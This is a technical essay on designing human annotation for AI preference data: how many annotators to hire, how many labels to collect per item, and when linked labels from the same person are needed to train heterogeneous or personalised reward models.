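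The company can't observe effort directly. The paper's remedy is to mix in golden questions, which look like ordinary items but have nearly certain answers, and to pay a bonus to annotators who do well on them. If the questions were matters of taste, the bonus would penalize annotators for unusual preferences. The checks also improve slowly as golden questions are added, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. With n golden questions, the relevant rate is 1/√(n log n), whereas ordinary statistical tests have an exponential rate.

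Checks like these raise the cost per person. Ten golden questions at $1 each would increase it from $20 to $30, and the best plan would then be about 430 people with 16 ordinary labels each. Those labels would be equivalent to about 2,800 independent ones, 22% fewer than before. The same checks would barely affect a budget spent on 20 people.

Training can justify a smaller pool if it brings annotators closer together. Suppose that $200 of training per person reduces ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 by making people apply the same standard. The best use of the $20,000 would then be to hire about 54 people to give 148 labels each, and their average would be as precise as that of the 606 untrained people. If the training also removes a shared bias, the 54 trained people are the better choice. This reasoning applies only when the company has a standard to teach, not when it wants to know what the public prefers.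 Training also doesn't always work, as the three psychiatrists' disagreements showed.

Sometimes no more qualified annotators are available at any price. If only three specialists are qualified for a task and ρ is 0.1, their labels can never provide more information than 30 independent ones. They reach half that limit after nine labels each and 90% of it after 81. After that, the company would do better to spend money on resolving the specialists' disagreements than on more of their labels.

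The limit disappears if those specialists are the whole population of interest. In Cochran's formula, the annotator term shrinks as the sample approaches the full population, and it reaches zero when everyone takes part. If the target is the joint judgement of a company's six policy staff, a study needs only those six as annotators, and hiring 600 members of the public instead would measure a different group's judgement.

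### Strong results from fewer than 20 annotators

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, which used language models to extend human labelling to 26 million pairs, is the most striking success with a small pool. Liu and colleagues report that it used fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors. Together they labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total and at least 4,000 per person on average. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

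The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Human labels contributed much of the gain. In a test on an earlier version of the data, eight rounds of filtering with human guidance raised the average score to 79.0, compared with 74.2 for filtering with only language models and a reward model.

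How the annotators worked also mattered. In one experiment, the same people labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model that initially scored 71.0. The gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also saw a description of the task and the qualities a good response should have, and 3.2 with the full protocol, which added search engines and AI assistants. The sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so chance could explain the smallest gain but not the largest. This supports spending more on each label, at least when annotators have facts to check.

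None of these experiments varied the number of annotators, so they can't show that 20 people did better than 600 would have. The project's success is compatible with the formula, because it concentrated on pairs where using few annotators loses little information. Annotators prioritized objective pairs with low controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Language models classified about 75% of all pairs as objective. If ρ was as low as 0.001 for these pairs, 100,000 labels from 20 people would be equivalent to about 16,700 independent labels, compared with about 400 if ρ was 0.05.

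The 26 million machine-checked pairs increase B but add no people. Guidance from the team's labels raised the language models' agreement with the team on subjective pairs from 63% to 84%, so the process was good at reproducing the judgement of fewer than 20 people. Adding more AI judges wouldn't necessarily add independent opinions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that a large panel can be equivalent to only a few votes because models share errors.

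There is a separate calculation for how much human checking a cheap automatic rater needs. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the best share of items to send to the expensive rater as:

√[(cheap cost ÷ expensive cost) × error ÷ (variance − error)]

Here the error is the cheap rater's mean squared error, and the variance is the variance of the expensive rater's labels. If a machine label costs $0.01, a human label costs $1 and the error is a fifth of the variance, people should label 5% of the items. The formula doesn't account for which person gives each human label, so the company still has to decide how many people should share that 5%.

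The reward model's high benchmark scores are weak evidence that it captures differences between people, because most of the benchmarks test little about them. Liu and colleagues say that most of the benchmark labels were generated synthetically or automatically. Several benchmarks are based on mathematics, code or other questions with a correct answer. A small team with good tools can teach a model to recognise correct answers without representing anyone else's tastes.

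One benchmark, PPE Preference, does test strangers' preferences. It contains 16,000 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two chatbots' replies. The reward model predicted 77.3% of them, its lowest score on the seven benchmarks but far above the earlier 70-billion-parameter model's 64.2%. This is good evidence that labels from a few annotators can help a model predict other people's choices. However, the model also learned from other people's labels, which were in some of the more than 40 public datasets that supplied its 26 million pairs.

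This kind of score also can't show whether the model represents minority preferences. If visitors split 70–30 on every pair, a model that always picked the majority's choice would score 70%, whether it predicted a 70–30 split or unanimous agreement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences. More than 95% of their pairs are in English.

The reward model with the best average across benchmarks may not be the best at predicting the choices of the people a company cares about. Of 39 reward models, each trained on a different public dataset or mixture, the one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena choices was the best at predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, at 69.4%. One might expect this, since the training and test labels came from the same website. But its average over all seven benchmarks was 61.7, which put it in the bottom third.

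## More items or more labels per item

Once a company has hired its annotators, it has to decide whether each new label goes to a new item or to one that already has a label. If the number of annotators and their workloads are fixed, collecting more labels per item (K) means labeling fewer items (N). Some researchers recommend one label per item and others recommend more than ten. They differ mostly because they want the labels to measure different things.

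### Finding the better model on average

Many evaluations ask only which of two models does better on average. With the annotators and the total number of labels (B) fixed, only the item term in the variance formula for an average changes:

item variance ÷ N = item variance × K ÷ B

Labeling every item twice halves N and doubles this term, but it doesn't change the noise term, which depends only on B. One label per item is therefore the most precise plan however noisy the annotators are, although the choice matters less as noise increases.

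Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, compared rating more documents with collecting more ratings per document in machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, and three translators judged each document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They called a ranking stable if every significant difference between two systems in one simulated study had the same direction in another. Rankings were consistently more stable when studies had one rating on each of n documents than when they had two ratings on each of n/2.

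The translators' disagreement helps explain why, since much of it was specific to individual documents and averaged out over many. For English–Chinese, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average Kendall's tau of 0.29 on a single document and 0.85 over all the documents they shared, where 1 means identical rankings. Giving the same translator every system's version of a document also roughly doubled stability for English–German, because a harsh translator then lowered every system's score.

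For a fixed number of labels, labeling more items once is better than taking majority votes on fewer items, even when every item has a correct answer. Suppose each label is correct with probability 0.7. A majority of three is then correct 78% of the time. The signal in a comparison of two models is proportional to s, the probability that a label is correct minus the probability that it is wrong, which is 0.4 for one label and 0.57 for the majority of three. The majority vote therefore increases the signal by a factor of 1.42, but having a third as many items raises the standard error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. In general, if s is the value for a single label, a majority of three multiplies the signal by (3 − s²)/2, which never exceeds 1.5, so it is worse at any level of accuracy. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a general version in *Don't Label Twice*, showing that the best way to identify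 the better of two binary classifiers is to collect a single label for more samples.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many judgements such a comparison needs. If people prefer one model with probability 0.5 + δ, the number needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference is about:

n = 2.63 ÷ δ²

A model that wins 56% of comparisons therefore needs about 730 judgements. Collecting extra judgements on certain prompts can reduce that number if a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference between the models. Lee found that in Chatbot Arena and in MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, the difference was usually spread too widely for this to help. Lee checked whether judgements on the same prompt were correlated, but not whether judgements by the same annotator were, so 730 is a minimum.

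One good reason to label items more than once is that items can be expensive. A long conversation in which an expert tries to provoke a chatbot may cost far more to produce than to rate. If each item costs c_n and each label c_l, the same reasoning that gave the best workload per annotator gives the best number of labels per item:

K* = √[(c_n ÷ c_l) × remaining variance ÷ item variance]

With the pilot's made-up variances (55 and 30), K* is about four labels per item when an item costs $10 and a label costs $1. If an item costs 50 cents instead, K* is one.

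### Measuring how opinion divides

Other evaluations measure how closely a model matches the range of human opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated such an evaluation in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted distributions to real ratings, such as toxicity scores for social media comments, and used them to generate K human ratings per item and K responses from each of two models. One model's responses came from the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's came from a slightly distorted version of it.

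The best number of labels per item (K) depended on the metric. Mean absolute error is the average gap between a model's mean response to an item and the human mean. With this metric, the test detected the worse model more reliably when the same budget bought fewer items with more labels each, up to about 100 per item. Even with 1,000 items, reaching significance took at least 25 labels per item. More items worked better for a metric that counts the items on which each model comes closer to the humans. A small change in a model's error on an item may not affect this count. For example, if the two models' errors are 0.10 and 0.12, raising the first to 0.11 changes the mean error but not which model is closer.

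*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation to categorical labels, with K from 1 to 500. Accuracy here means how often a model's most common response to an item matches the humans' most common label. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's share of each answer and the humans' share. The table shows the smallest budget that reliably detected the worse model, and the best K at that budget.

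| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity comments | 2,500 labels, K = 1 | 1,000 labels, K = 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 labels, K = 1 | 500 labels, K = 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500 labels, K = 2 | 1,000 labels, K = 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 labels, K = 1 | 250 labels, K = 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 labels, K = 100 | 250 labels, K = 240 |

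In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) draw on their own team's work to recommend collecting more items to check whether a model matches the majority, and more labels per item, often more than ten, to capture the range of opinion.

The very high values of K are somewhat suspect. With 250 labels, K = 240 covers only one tweet. This can work in the simulation because the worse model's responses contain the same proportion of noise on every item, so any one item can show that it is worse. A real model may do well on most prompts and badly on a few, and a test with one item would probably miss the failures.

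The advantage can also be small. In simulations based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 labels in total, the better model had the lower total variation in 86% of runs with one label on each of 2,500 comments, 77% with 25 labels on each of 100 comments, and 87% with 250 labels on each of ten comments.

Part of the need for dense labels comes from the metric itself. Suppose 70% of people prefer the long answer to the necklace question. One model correctly predicts 70%, while another predicts 100%. The table shows their average errors against the share of labels that favour the long answer:

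| Metric | Labels per item | Model that predicts 70% | Model that predicts 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Absolute error | 10 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Squared error | 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

With one label per item, absolute error favours the model that ignores the minority. Ten labels correct the ranking, but so does squaring the error. If a share p of people prefer the long answer and the model predicts q, the expected squared error against a single label is:

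p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part is the same for both models, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With this way of scoring predictions, a company can use one label per item to compare how well models predict the range of opinion, and labeling more items will again give a more precise comparison than collecting more labels per item.

With only one label per item, you can't tell how good the better model is. A squared error of 0.21 could come from perfect predictions about items on which annotators disagree, or from poor predictions about items on which they all agree. The unavoidable part of the error, p(1 − p), is half the rate at which two annotators disagree, so estimating it takes two labels on at least some items.

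### Following the same annotators across items

*Forest vs Tree* and the simulation by Homan and colleagues both treat every label as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real labels with annotator identifiers to find out what happens when people label many items. They resampled three datasets: 350 DICES conversations that all 123 annotators had rated, 4,554 D3code items rated by 4,309 people in 21 countries, and 107,620 toxicity comments rated by 17,280 people. The three resampling schemes differ in whether a person's labels stay together:

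| Scheme | How it draws the labels | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Draw items, then one set of annotators for all of them | DICES |
| Separate | Draw items, then a new set of annotators for each item | DICES, D3code, toxicity |
| Batched | Draw batches of 20 items, then items within each batch and one set of annotators per batch | Toxicity |

Each simulated test used a set of human labels as the reference. The "better model" was a second draw of human labels on the same items. The "worse model" was another such draw with some responses changed at random (30% in the main results). The researchers repeated this 1,000 times and compared the results with runs in which they shuffled the two models' responses together. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and values of K up to 100.

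Keeping each person's labels together made the worse model harder to detect. With 5,000 DICES labels, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 under the separate scheme to 0.045 under the crossed one. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large between two equally good models.) The table gives the smallest budget with a p-value below 0.05 and the best K at that budget:

| Dataset and metric | Separate annotators for each item | Same annotators across items |
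|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 labels, K = 40 | 5,000 labels, K = 40 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 labels, K = 40 | 1,000 labels, K = 100 |
| DICES, Jensen–Shannon distance | 1,000 labels, K = 40 | 1,000 labels, K = 100 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 labels, K = 1 | 2,500 labels, K = 1 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 labels, K = 9 | 1,000 labels, K = 20 |

Jensen–Shannon distance and mean absolute error both compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of the humans' answers here. For both metrics, the best K on DICES rose from 40 to 100, the largest value the researchers tried, so the true optimum could be higher. At 1,000 labels, K = 100 leaves only ten conversations. For toxicity, the budget needed for accuracy rose fivefold, but one label per comment was still best for accuracy, as well as for precision, recall and F1, which also score a model against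 the majority label.

Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset builders seriously consider more annotators per item. The DICES result also supports a larger pool, because in a crossed design K equals the number of annotators (A). Going from K = 40 to K = 100 means hiring 60 more people, and at K = 1 one person labels everything. In the batched scheme, which is closer to ordinary practice, each batch of 20 comments gets its own annotator at K = 1. About 125 people therefore label 2,500 comments, and single labels do well. Korn and Welty explain the trade-off with a restaurant where either 1,000 people try one meal each or 20 people try the same 50 meals, an example that also changes the size of the pool.

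The exact values of K are unreliable for other reasons too. For accuracy on DICES, *Forest vs Tree* gives K = 1 and 1,000 labels, whereas the separate scheme gives K = 40 and 5,000 labels. Neither tracks individual annotators across items, so the difference must come from other choices, such as whether to generate labels from a fitted distribution or resample real ones. The toxicity data also has only five labels per comment, so a simulated K of 20 repeats labels from the same few people. When the researchers cut DICES to five annotators, its p-values showed much the same pattern as those for toxicity. Some of the difference between the two datasets may therefore come from how many people rated each item rather than what they rated.

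### Pinning down a single item

Sometimes a company needs to know the answer for each item, for example to decide whether a particular response breaks its policy or to study why people disagree about it. In these cases, labels on other items can't replace repeated labels on the same item. Riley and colleagues cite a machine translation study by Graham and colleagues (2015), which concluded that crowdworkers' scores needed at least 15 ratings per item to correlate well with the true scores. One rating per document can still be enough for ranking systems, because the errors only need to average out across documents.

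Lee's formula also gives a rough idea of how many labels it takes to establish which answer most people favour on one item:

| True split of opinion | Labels needed on that item |
|---|---|
| 90–10 | 16 |
| 70–30 | 66 |
| 60–40 | 263 |

Ten or twenty labels are enough to identify an item with a lopsided split, but too few to distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one. On items where nearly everyone agrees, most of those labels are wasted. If 98% of people would give the same answer, a second label matches the first 96% of the time.

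The benefit of extra labels per item also falls quickly on real data. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) predicted how one annotator would label the emotion in a line of dialogue from other annotators' labels for the same line. In three datasets, the second of those labels improved the prediction only 32–38% as much as the first. Each line had just three annotators, so these results can't show how much a tenth label would add.

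### Labels for training

Researchers have debated whether to label training examples more than once since well before RLHF. As Homan and colleagues recount, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis asked in 2008 when several noisy labels per example make a trained model more accurate. Lin, Mausam and Weld argued in 2014 that new examples with one label each are usually more valuable than extra labels on old ones.

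Single labels can work because a model learns from similar examples together. Suppose ten nearly identical pairs have one label each, and seven of the ten favour the longer response. The best-fitting gap in Bradley–Terry scores is 0.85, the same as for one pair with ten labels split seven to three. The ten pairs also expose the model to ten prompts. Single labels work less well when a pair resembles nothing else in the data, or when a flexible model memorises individual labels. One label can't show that opinion on a pair was divided, so a model that fits it exactly becomes far too confident.

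When labels are very noisy, collecting more labels per item can be more useful than labelling more items. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled noise to the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabelling old examples became increasingly more important than labelling new ones. Digits have correct labels, though, whereas an extra label on a matter of taste may differ because the annotator has a different preference. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, criticise relabelling research for treating such disagreement as error.

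How the extra labels are used also matters. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compare training on every label with training on one combined label per item. In their theoretical model, a method that uses every label learns faster if it correctly describes how people label, or can learn to. Training on combined labels is slower but more reliable when that description is wrong. A company that pays for several labels should therefore store them separately, since it can combine them later.

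Recent work on reward models bears on this question but doesn't settle it. *ResponseRank* trains on single labels from MultiPref and evaluates against the majority of all four labels. Using the labels this way is sensible, but the paper doesn't test that choice. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set and gained almost nothing, whereas 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model. More items are therefore not always better. But curation changed both which pairs went into training and how reliable their labels were, so the result doesn't show that the 12 million pairs needed second labels.

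MultiPref already has the labels needed for a direct test. Researchers could train one reward model on a single label for every comparison and another on all four labels for a random quarter of the comparisons. Both would use about 10,460 labels. Researchers could then score the two models on new comparisons, against both individual and majority labels, to see whether the extra labels help when annotators disagree.

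### A mixed plan

Until someone runs that test, the safest default is to give most items one label and reserve part of the budget for a small, densely labelled subset, much as Community Alignment does. Here is one way to divide 12,000 labels:

| Purpose | Items | Labels per item | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 |
| Second opinions on doubtful training items | 500 of the 9,000 | 2 more | 1,000 |
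| Testing and measuring disagreement | 100 others | 20 | 2,000 |

The second opinions follow a strategy from *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), in which every example gets one label and each further label goes to the example with the most uncertain answer. The strategy needs two changes for preference data. First, all the items look equally certain after one label each, so the company needs another signal to choose which to relabel, such as a first reward model confidently predicting the opposite choice. Second, it needs a cap on labels per item, because an item with evenly divided labels would otherwise keep receiving more indefinitely. Two more labels will often reveal a mistake in the first, but if those two disagree with each other, the item is probably contested and the company should keep all three labels.

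The company should choose the 100 items that get 20 labels each at random, because picking controversial ones would exaggerate how much people disagree. It should also draw a new group of 20 annotators from the whole pool for each item. If the same 20 people labelled all 100, their shared tastes would affect every result. With 20 labels, the standard error of an item's split is about 11 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. If the company only wants the average rate of disagreement, two labels on each of 1,000 items would be enough and would cover more kinds of prompt.

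The company can use the results from the dense subset to decide how to divide the next round's labels between new items and repeat labels. If two annotators rarely disagree on an item, nearly all the labels can go to new items. If they disagree often, the company should first check whether its instructions are unclear, since extra labels won't fix that. If the instructions are clear and people still disagree, it should enlarge the dense subset if it needs to know how opinion divides on particular items, or keep adding new items if it only needs to rank models.

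## When several labels from the same person are needed

If recruitment cost nothing, taking one label from each person would give the most precise estimate of an average. But several labels from the same person are needed to tell whether people hold different preferences or just answer inconsistently, and some ways of training a reward model depend on that distinction.

### Different populations, same labels

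Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent on the necklace question and picks the long answer half the time. In another population, half of the people pick it 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. A label from a random person favours the long answer with probability 0.5 in both cases, so one label from each of a million people would not distinguish the two populations.

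Two labels from each person distinguish the populations. In the indifferent population, the chance that someone picks the long answer twice is 0.5², or 0.25. In the divided population, it is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 0.41.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this result and adds a third possibility, that some people pick at random because the form doesn't let them answer "no preference".

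| Population | Labels favouring the long answer | Same person picks it twice | Same person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Two equal camps | 50% | 41% | 18% |
| Everyone would say "no preference" | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Repeated labels from the same person distinguish the two camps from the other populations, but only a "no preference" option distinguishes people who waver from people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues suggest a different response to each population: average out the noise, personalise the chatbot, or ask for more information. In their simulations, a decision rule for choosing among the three was reliable only with both repeated labels and a "no preference" option.

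Diagnosing every item this way would take a very large number of labels. The simulations used 512 ordinary labels per comparison, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with the extra option. Under the paper's mathematical guarantee, it would take about 9,000 repeated pairs to be 95% sure of the right diagnosis for one comparison in the simulated populations. Pooling repeats across items requires far fewer. If self-disagreement averaged 18%, the 600 repeats in the earlier pilot would estimate it to within about three percentage points, assuming independent repeats.

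The two labels can be on different items. Suppose the groups that disagree about the necklace answers also disagree about the length of a travel guide. The chance that one person picks the long response both times is again 41%, compared with 25% if the two preferences were unrelated. Labels from the same person on different items therefore reveal tendencies that carry over between items, which are the ones a reward model can use on new prompts.

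### Anonymous labels and the average reward

A company that only wants to know what share of people would choose each response doesn't need linked labels. That share is 50% in all three populations. Anonymous labels become a problem when the company also wants to take into account how strongly people feel.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume that people belong to types, each with its own reward function, and that the chatbot should maximise the average reward across people. They prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to reliably learn even the ranking of responses by average reward.

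In one of the paper's examples, 90% of people score response B 0.5 points above response A, while the other 10% find B offensive and score it 10.5 points below A. The average gap is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.6, so A has the higher average reward, yet 56% of labels favour B. B would also get 56% of the labels in a population where everyone preferred it by 0.24 points, but there B would have the higher average reward. No method can rank the responses correctly in both populations from the 56% alone.

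The general proof is similar. It starts with any population, multiplies everyone's scores by 100, and adds indifferent people until the original population makes up 1% of the total. The average reward hasn't changed, but 99% of the labels are now coin flips. Repeating this with larger multipliers makes the labels as uninformative as you like, so no fixed number of labels is enough for every population with the same average reward.

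Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with just two annotators and two responses, the error in estimating average scores can be arbitrarily large, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons. Suppose one annotator picks a response with probability 2/3 + τ and the other picks it with probability 2/3 − τ. Overall, they pick it 67% of the time whatever τ is, but the average gap between the two responses' scores is 0.69 when τ is 0, 1.41 when τ is 0.30 and 2.51 when τ is 0.33, and it grows without limit as τ approaches 1/3. The theorem does not rule out learning from anonymous data in every setting, and Procaccia and colleagues note that other researchers have obtained positive results when there are enough alternatives to compare.

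These results matter only if the average reward is the right target, which is debatable. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a large reward gap means only that a person nearly always gives the same answer. Someone who mildly but with perfect consistency prefers short replies would be treated as having an extremely strong preference. Averaging rewards therefore gives the most influence to the most consistent annotators, and a company may reasonably prefer to count everyone equally. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of target is social and political, and that defining it by choice probabilities may sometimes be better.

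The practical difference can also be small. For most of the Pew Research Center survey questions they examined, the average reward ranked the options in the same order as Borda count, the voting rule that standard preference training implicitly follows. They suggest this is because the political groups in the surveys often gave similar answers.

### Correcting the reward with linked labels

Shirali and colleagues propose an approximate correction that needs only two labels from each person. It starts with a model that predicts J, the probability that one person makes two particular choices. The two training labels can come from different comparisons. The researchers then apply the model to the same comparison twice:

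- J₁ is the probability that a random person picks B both times.
- J₂ is the probability that the person picks B once and then A.

Their sum is the overall probability of picking B. The variance of the score gap across people is then approximately:

V = [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] ÷ s²

where s is the slope of the logistic curve at the average gap. The part in square brackets is the variance of people's choice probabilities, the quantity that the pilot's quick check estimates from disagreement rates. Dividing by s² converts it from probabilities to scores.

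For the population with two camps, J₁ is 0.41 and J₂ is 0.09, so the overall probability is 0.5 and the variance of the choice probabilities is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The slope of the logistic curve at 50% is 0.25, which gives V = 0.16/0.25² = 2.56. The true variance is 4.8, because choosing a response 90% of the time corresponds to a gap of 2.2 and choosing it 10% of the time to a gap of −2.2. The formula recovers about half of the variance because it approximates the logistic curve with a straight line, while the actual curve flattens towards 0 and 1.

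The correction then adjusts direct preference optimisation. When people differ, their labels are usually closer to 50:50 than expected from the average score gap, so the corrected method enlarges the gap. In the two-camp example the average gap is zero, so enlarging it has no effect.

Several assumptions limit the method:

- People's choices must follow the assumed curve, and differences between them must be small enough for the approximation to work.
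- One person's two labels must be independent once we know their tastes. If someone remembers an earlier answer, or gives both labels in the same bad mood, the method mistakes this for a stable difference.
- The joint model must predict repeated comparisons accurately, even if its training data contain none. Including some true repeats would allow the company to check this.

The example with the offensive response violates the assumption that differences are small. Ordinary training estimates a gap of 0.24 in favour of B. The correction raises that estimate to about 0.28, but the true average is −0.6. Linked labels contain evidence of a minority with extreme views, but this formula doesn't use it well.

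Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in a small artificial environment with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of people. Ordinary direct preference optimisation favoured compromise responses, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Making the correction stronger than in the theory helped further.

### Labels from every type of person

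The same researchers ran a larger test with Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, but without linked pairs. They took 160,800 pairs of responses from HH and replaced the human labels with simulated ones. One type of simulated person preferred long texts, another short and a third medium. For the baseline, a randomly chosen type labelled each pair once. For the alternative, all three types labelled each pair repeatedly until they agreed, and the researchers kept only the agreed label.

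| Method | One label from a random type | Agreed label from all three types |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The percentages show how often each trained model ranked two test responses in the same order as the true average reward. Both methods improved in all five training runs, by an average of 4.3 points.

Agreement works because it combines the strength of everyone's preferences. Suppose one type picks B 90% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time. They both pick B in 36% of rounds and both pick A in 6%, so 86% of their agreements favour B. That corresponds to a gap of 1.79, and dividing by two, the number of types, gives 0.90, the average of their two gaps. Anonymous labels would favour B 65% of the time, which implies a gap of only 0.62.

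The experiment doesn't show that this is a good way to spend a fixed budget. The agreed labels required at least three times as many simulated labels as the baseline, and probably far more. If three types pick B 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, they all agree in only 9% of rounds, so agreement takes 11 rounds, or 33 labels, on average. Real annotators would remember the question long before the eleventh round. A company would also have to know every annotator's type in advance, and the evidence on demographic groups suggests that recruiting by age or ethnicity would not reveal it.

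This waste is hard to avoid with direct methods. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any training objective of this general kind that is guaranteed to find the best chatbot must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, and relabeling the data with the averages. Each reward model then needs enough labels from its own type.

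### Rankings of three or more responses

Asking people to compare more than two responses is another way to detect differences in taste. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say that rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify how preferences vary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues for collecting richer feedback than pairwise choices. "Necessary" is too strong as a general rule, since repeated comparisons by the same person also reveal variation, but it can be true when each label is a separate, anonymous comparison.

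In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) model the appeal of each response as varying from choice to choice and following a bell curve. The appeal of two responses can be correlated, for example when people who like one short answer tend to like another. The researchers prove that no number of pairwise choices can determine these correlations, but that choosing the best of three responses can.

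If half of a population prefers short answers and half prefers long ones, pairwise comparisons among two similar short answers and one long one can all come out at 50:50, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. When people choose the best of all three, the divided population picks the long answer about 50% of the time and each short answer about 25% of the time, while the indifferent population picks each answer a third of the time.

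This result partly restores the case for collecting one label per person, because a single three-way choice from each of many people is enough to tell these two populations apart. But many people must judge the same responses, which is unusual in preference datasets. A choice made in one sitting may also reflect a passing mood rather than lasting taste, and a choice among three answers to one prompt doesn't show whether a person who likes short answers there will like them for other prompts.

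Some projects already collect this information. For example, each InstructGPT ranking is a set of linked comparisons by one person. A company that splits rankings into pairs should record which pairs came from the same ranking.

### Models of individual preferences

Personalised reward models provide the strongest reason to collect several labels from each person. In the population with two camps, a chatbot that knows nothing about its user can give the preferred answer only half the time. If it knows the user's camp, it can do so 90% of the time. In the indifferent population, knowing the user doesn't help. Barreto and colleagues express the general comparison as:

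E[max(p_h, 1 − p_h)] ≥ max(E[p_h], 1 − E[p_h])

The left side is the success rate of a chatbot with access to each user's preferences, and the right side is the success rate of a chatbot with access only to the population average.

Weak tastes take many more labels to learn than strong ones. With the two firm camps, one label identifies a person's camp correctly 90% of the time, and the majority of three labels does so 97% of the time. In the earlier example with weaker tastes, annotators' weights on length had a standard deviation of 0.3 per 100 words. If choices are close and the responses differ by 100 words, an estimate of one person's weight from m labels has a variance of about 4/m. It takes about 44 labels for this to fall to 0.09, the variance between annotators. With fewer labels, the population average is a better guess at a person's weight than an estimate from that person's labels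 alone.

Choosing more informative pairs can reduce the number of labels needed from each person. If the two responses differ by 300 words instead of 100, each choice gives roughly nine times as much information about the person's length preference, and about five labels are enough.

A full reward model has many more features to learn, so treating each person separately would require an enormous number of labels. Models can avoid this by assuming that people weigh the same features differently. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, studied this approach for recommendation systems. They arranged scores in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, and assumed that r hidden features explain the whole table. Each person then has r weights and each item has r values. The number of comparisons needed per person is roughly:

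r × (1 + number of items ÷ number of people)

With 500 items and five features, this comes to 30 comparisons per person for a pool of 100 people and 7.5 for a pool of 1,000. Modelling each person separately would take on the order of 2,500 per person. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirement changes with pool size, not how many labels to order. A larger pool reduces the number per person because everyone's labels help estimate the items' features. But the number never falls below r, the number of features, because each person's weights have to be estimated from their own labels.

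Park and colleagues assume a fixed list of items that many people compare, such as films. Chatbot responses are nearly always new, so a reward model has to describe them by features that can be measured in any text. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model of this kind, in which each item has d known features and each person prefers items close to their own ideal. Everyone shares the same measure of distance, which determines how much each feature and each combination of features counts.

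With ten features, the shared measure has 55 unknown numbers and each person's ideal has ten more, so one person alone would need to make at least 65 comparisons. Fifty people could split the comparisons needed for the shared 55, so they would need about 11 each on average, and no one could make fewer than ten. Each person's comparisons must also vary enough. If all of someone's pairs differ only in length, even many comparisons won't show whether that person cares about politeness. The whole project also needs at least 66 different items.

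These minimums assume that people report exactly how much closer one item is to their ideal than the other. In practice, the numbers needed will be higher, because annotators only say which response they prefer and sometimes contradict themselves. Canal and colleagues also derive error guarantees for noisy choices, which show the same benefit from sharing the measure across people.

Barreto and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They use labels with annotator identifiers to learn a set of features shared across the whole pool, and they model each person's reward as a weighted sum of those features. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, which takes a few examples.

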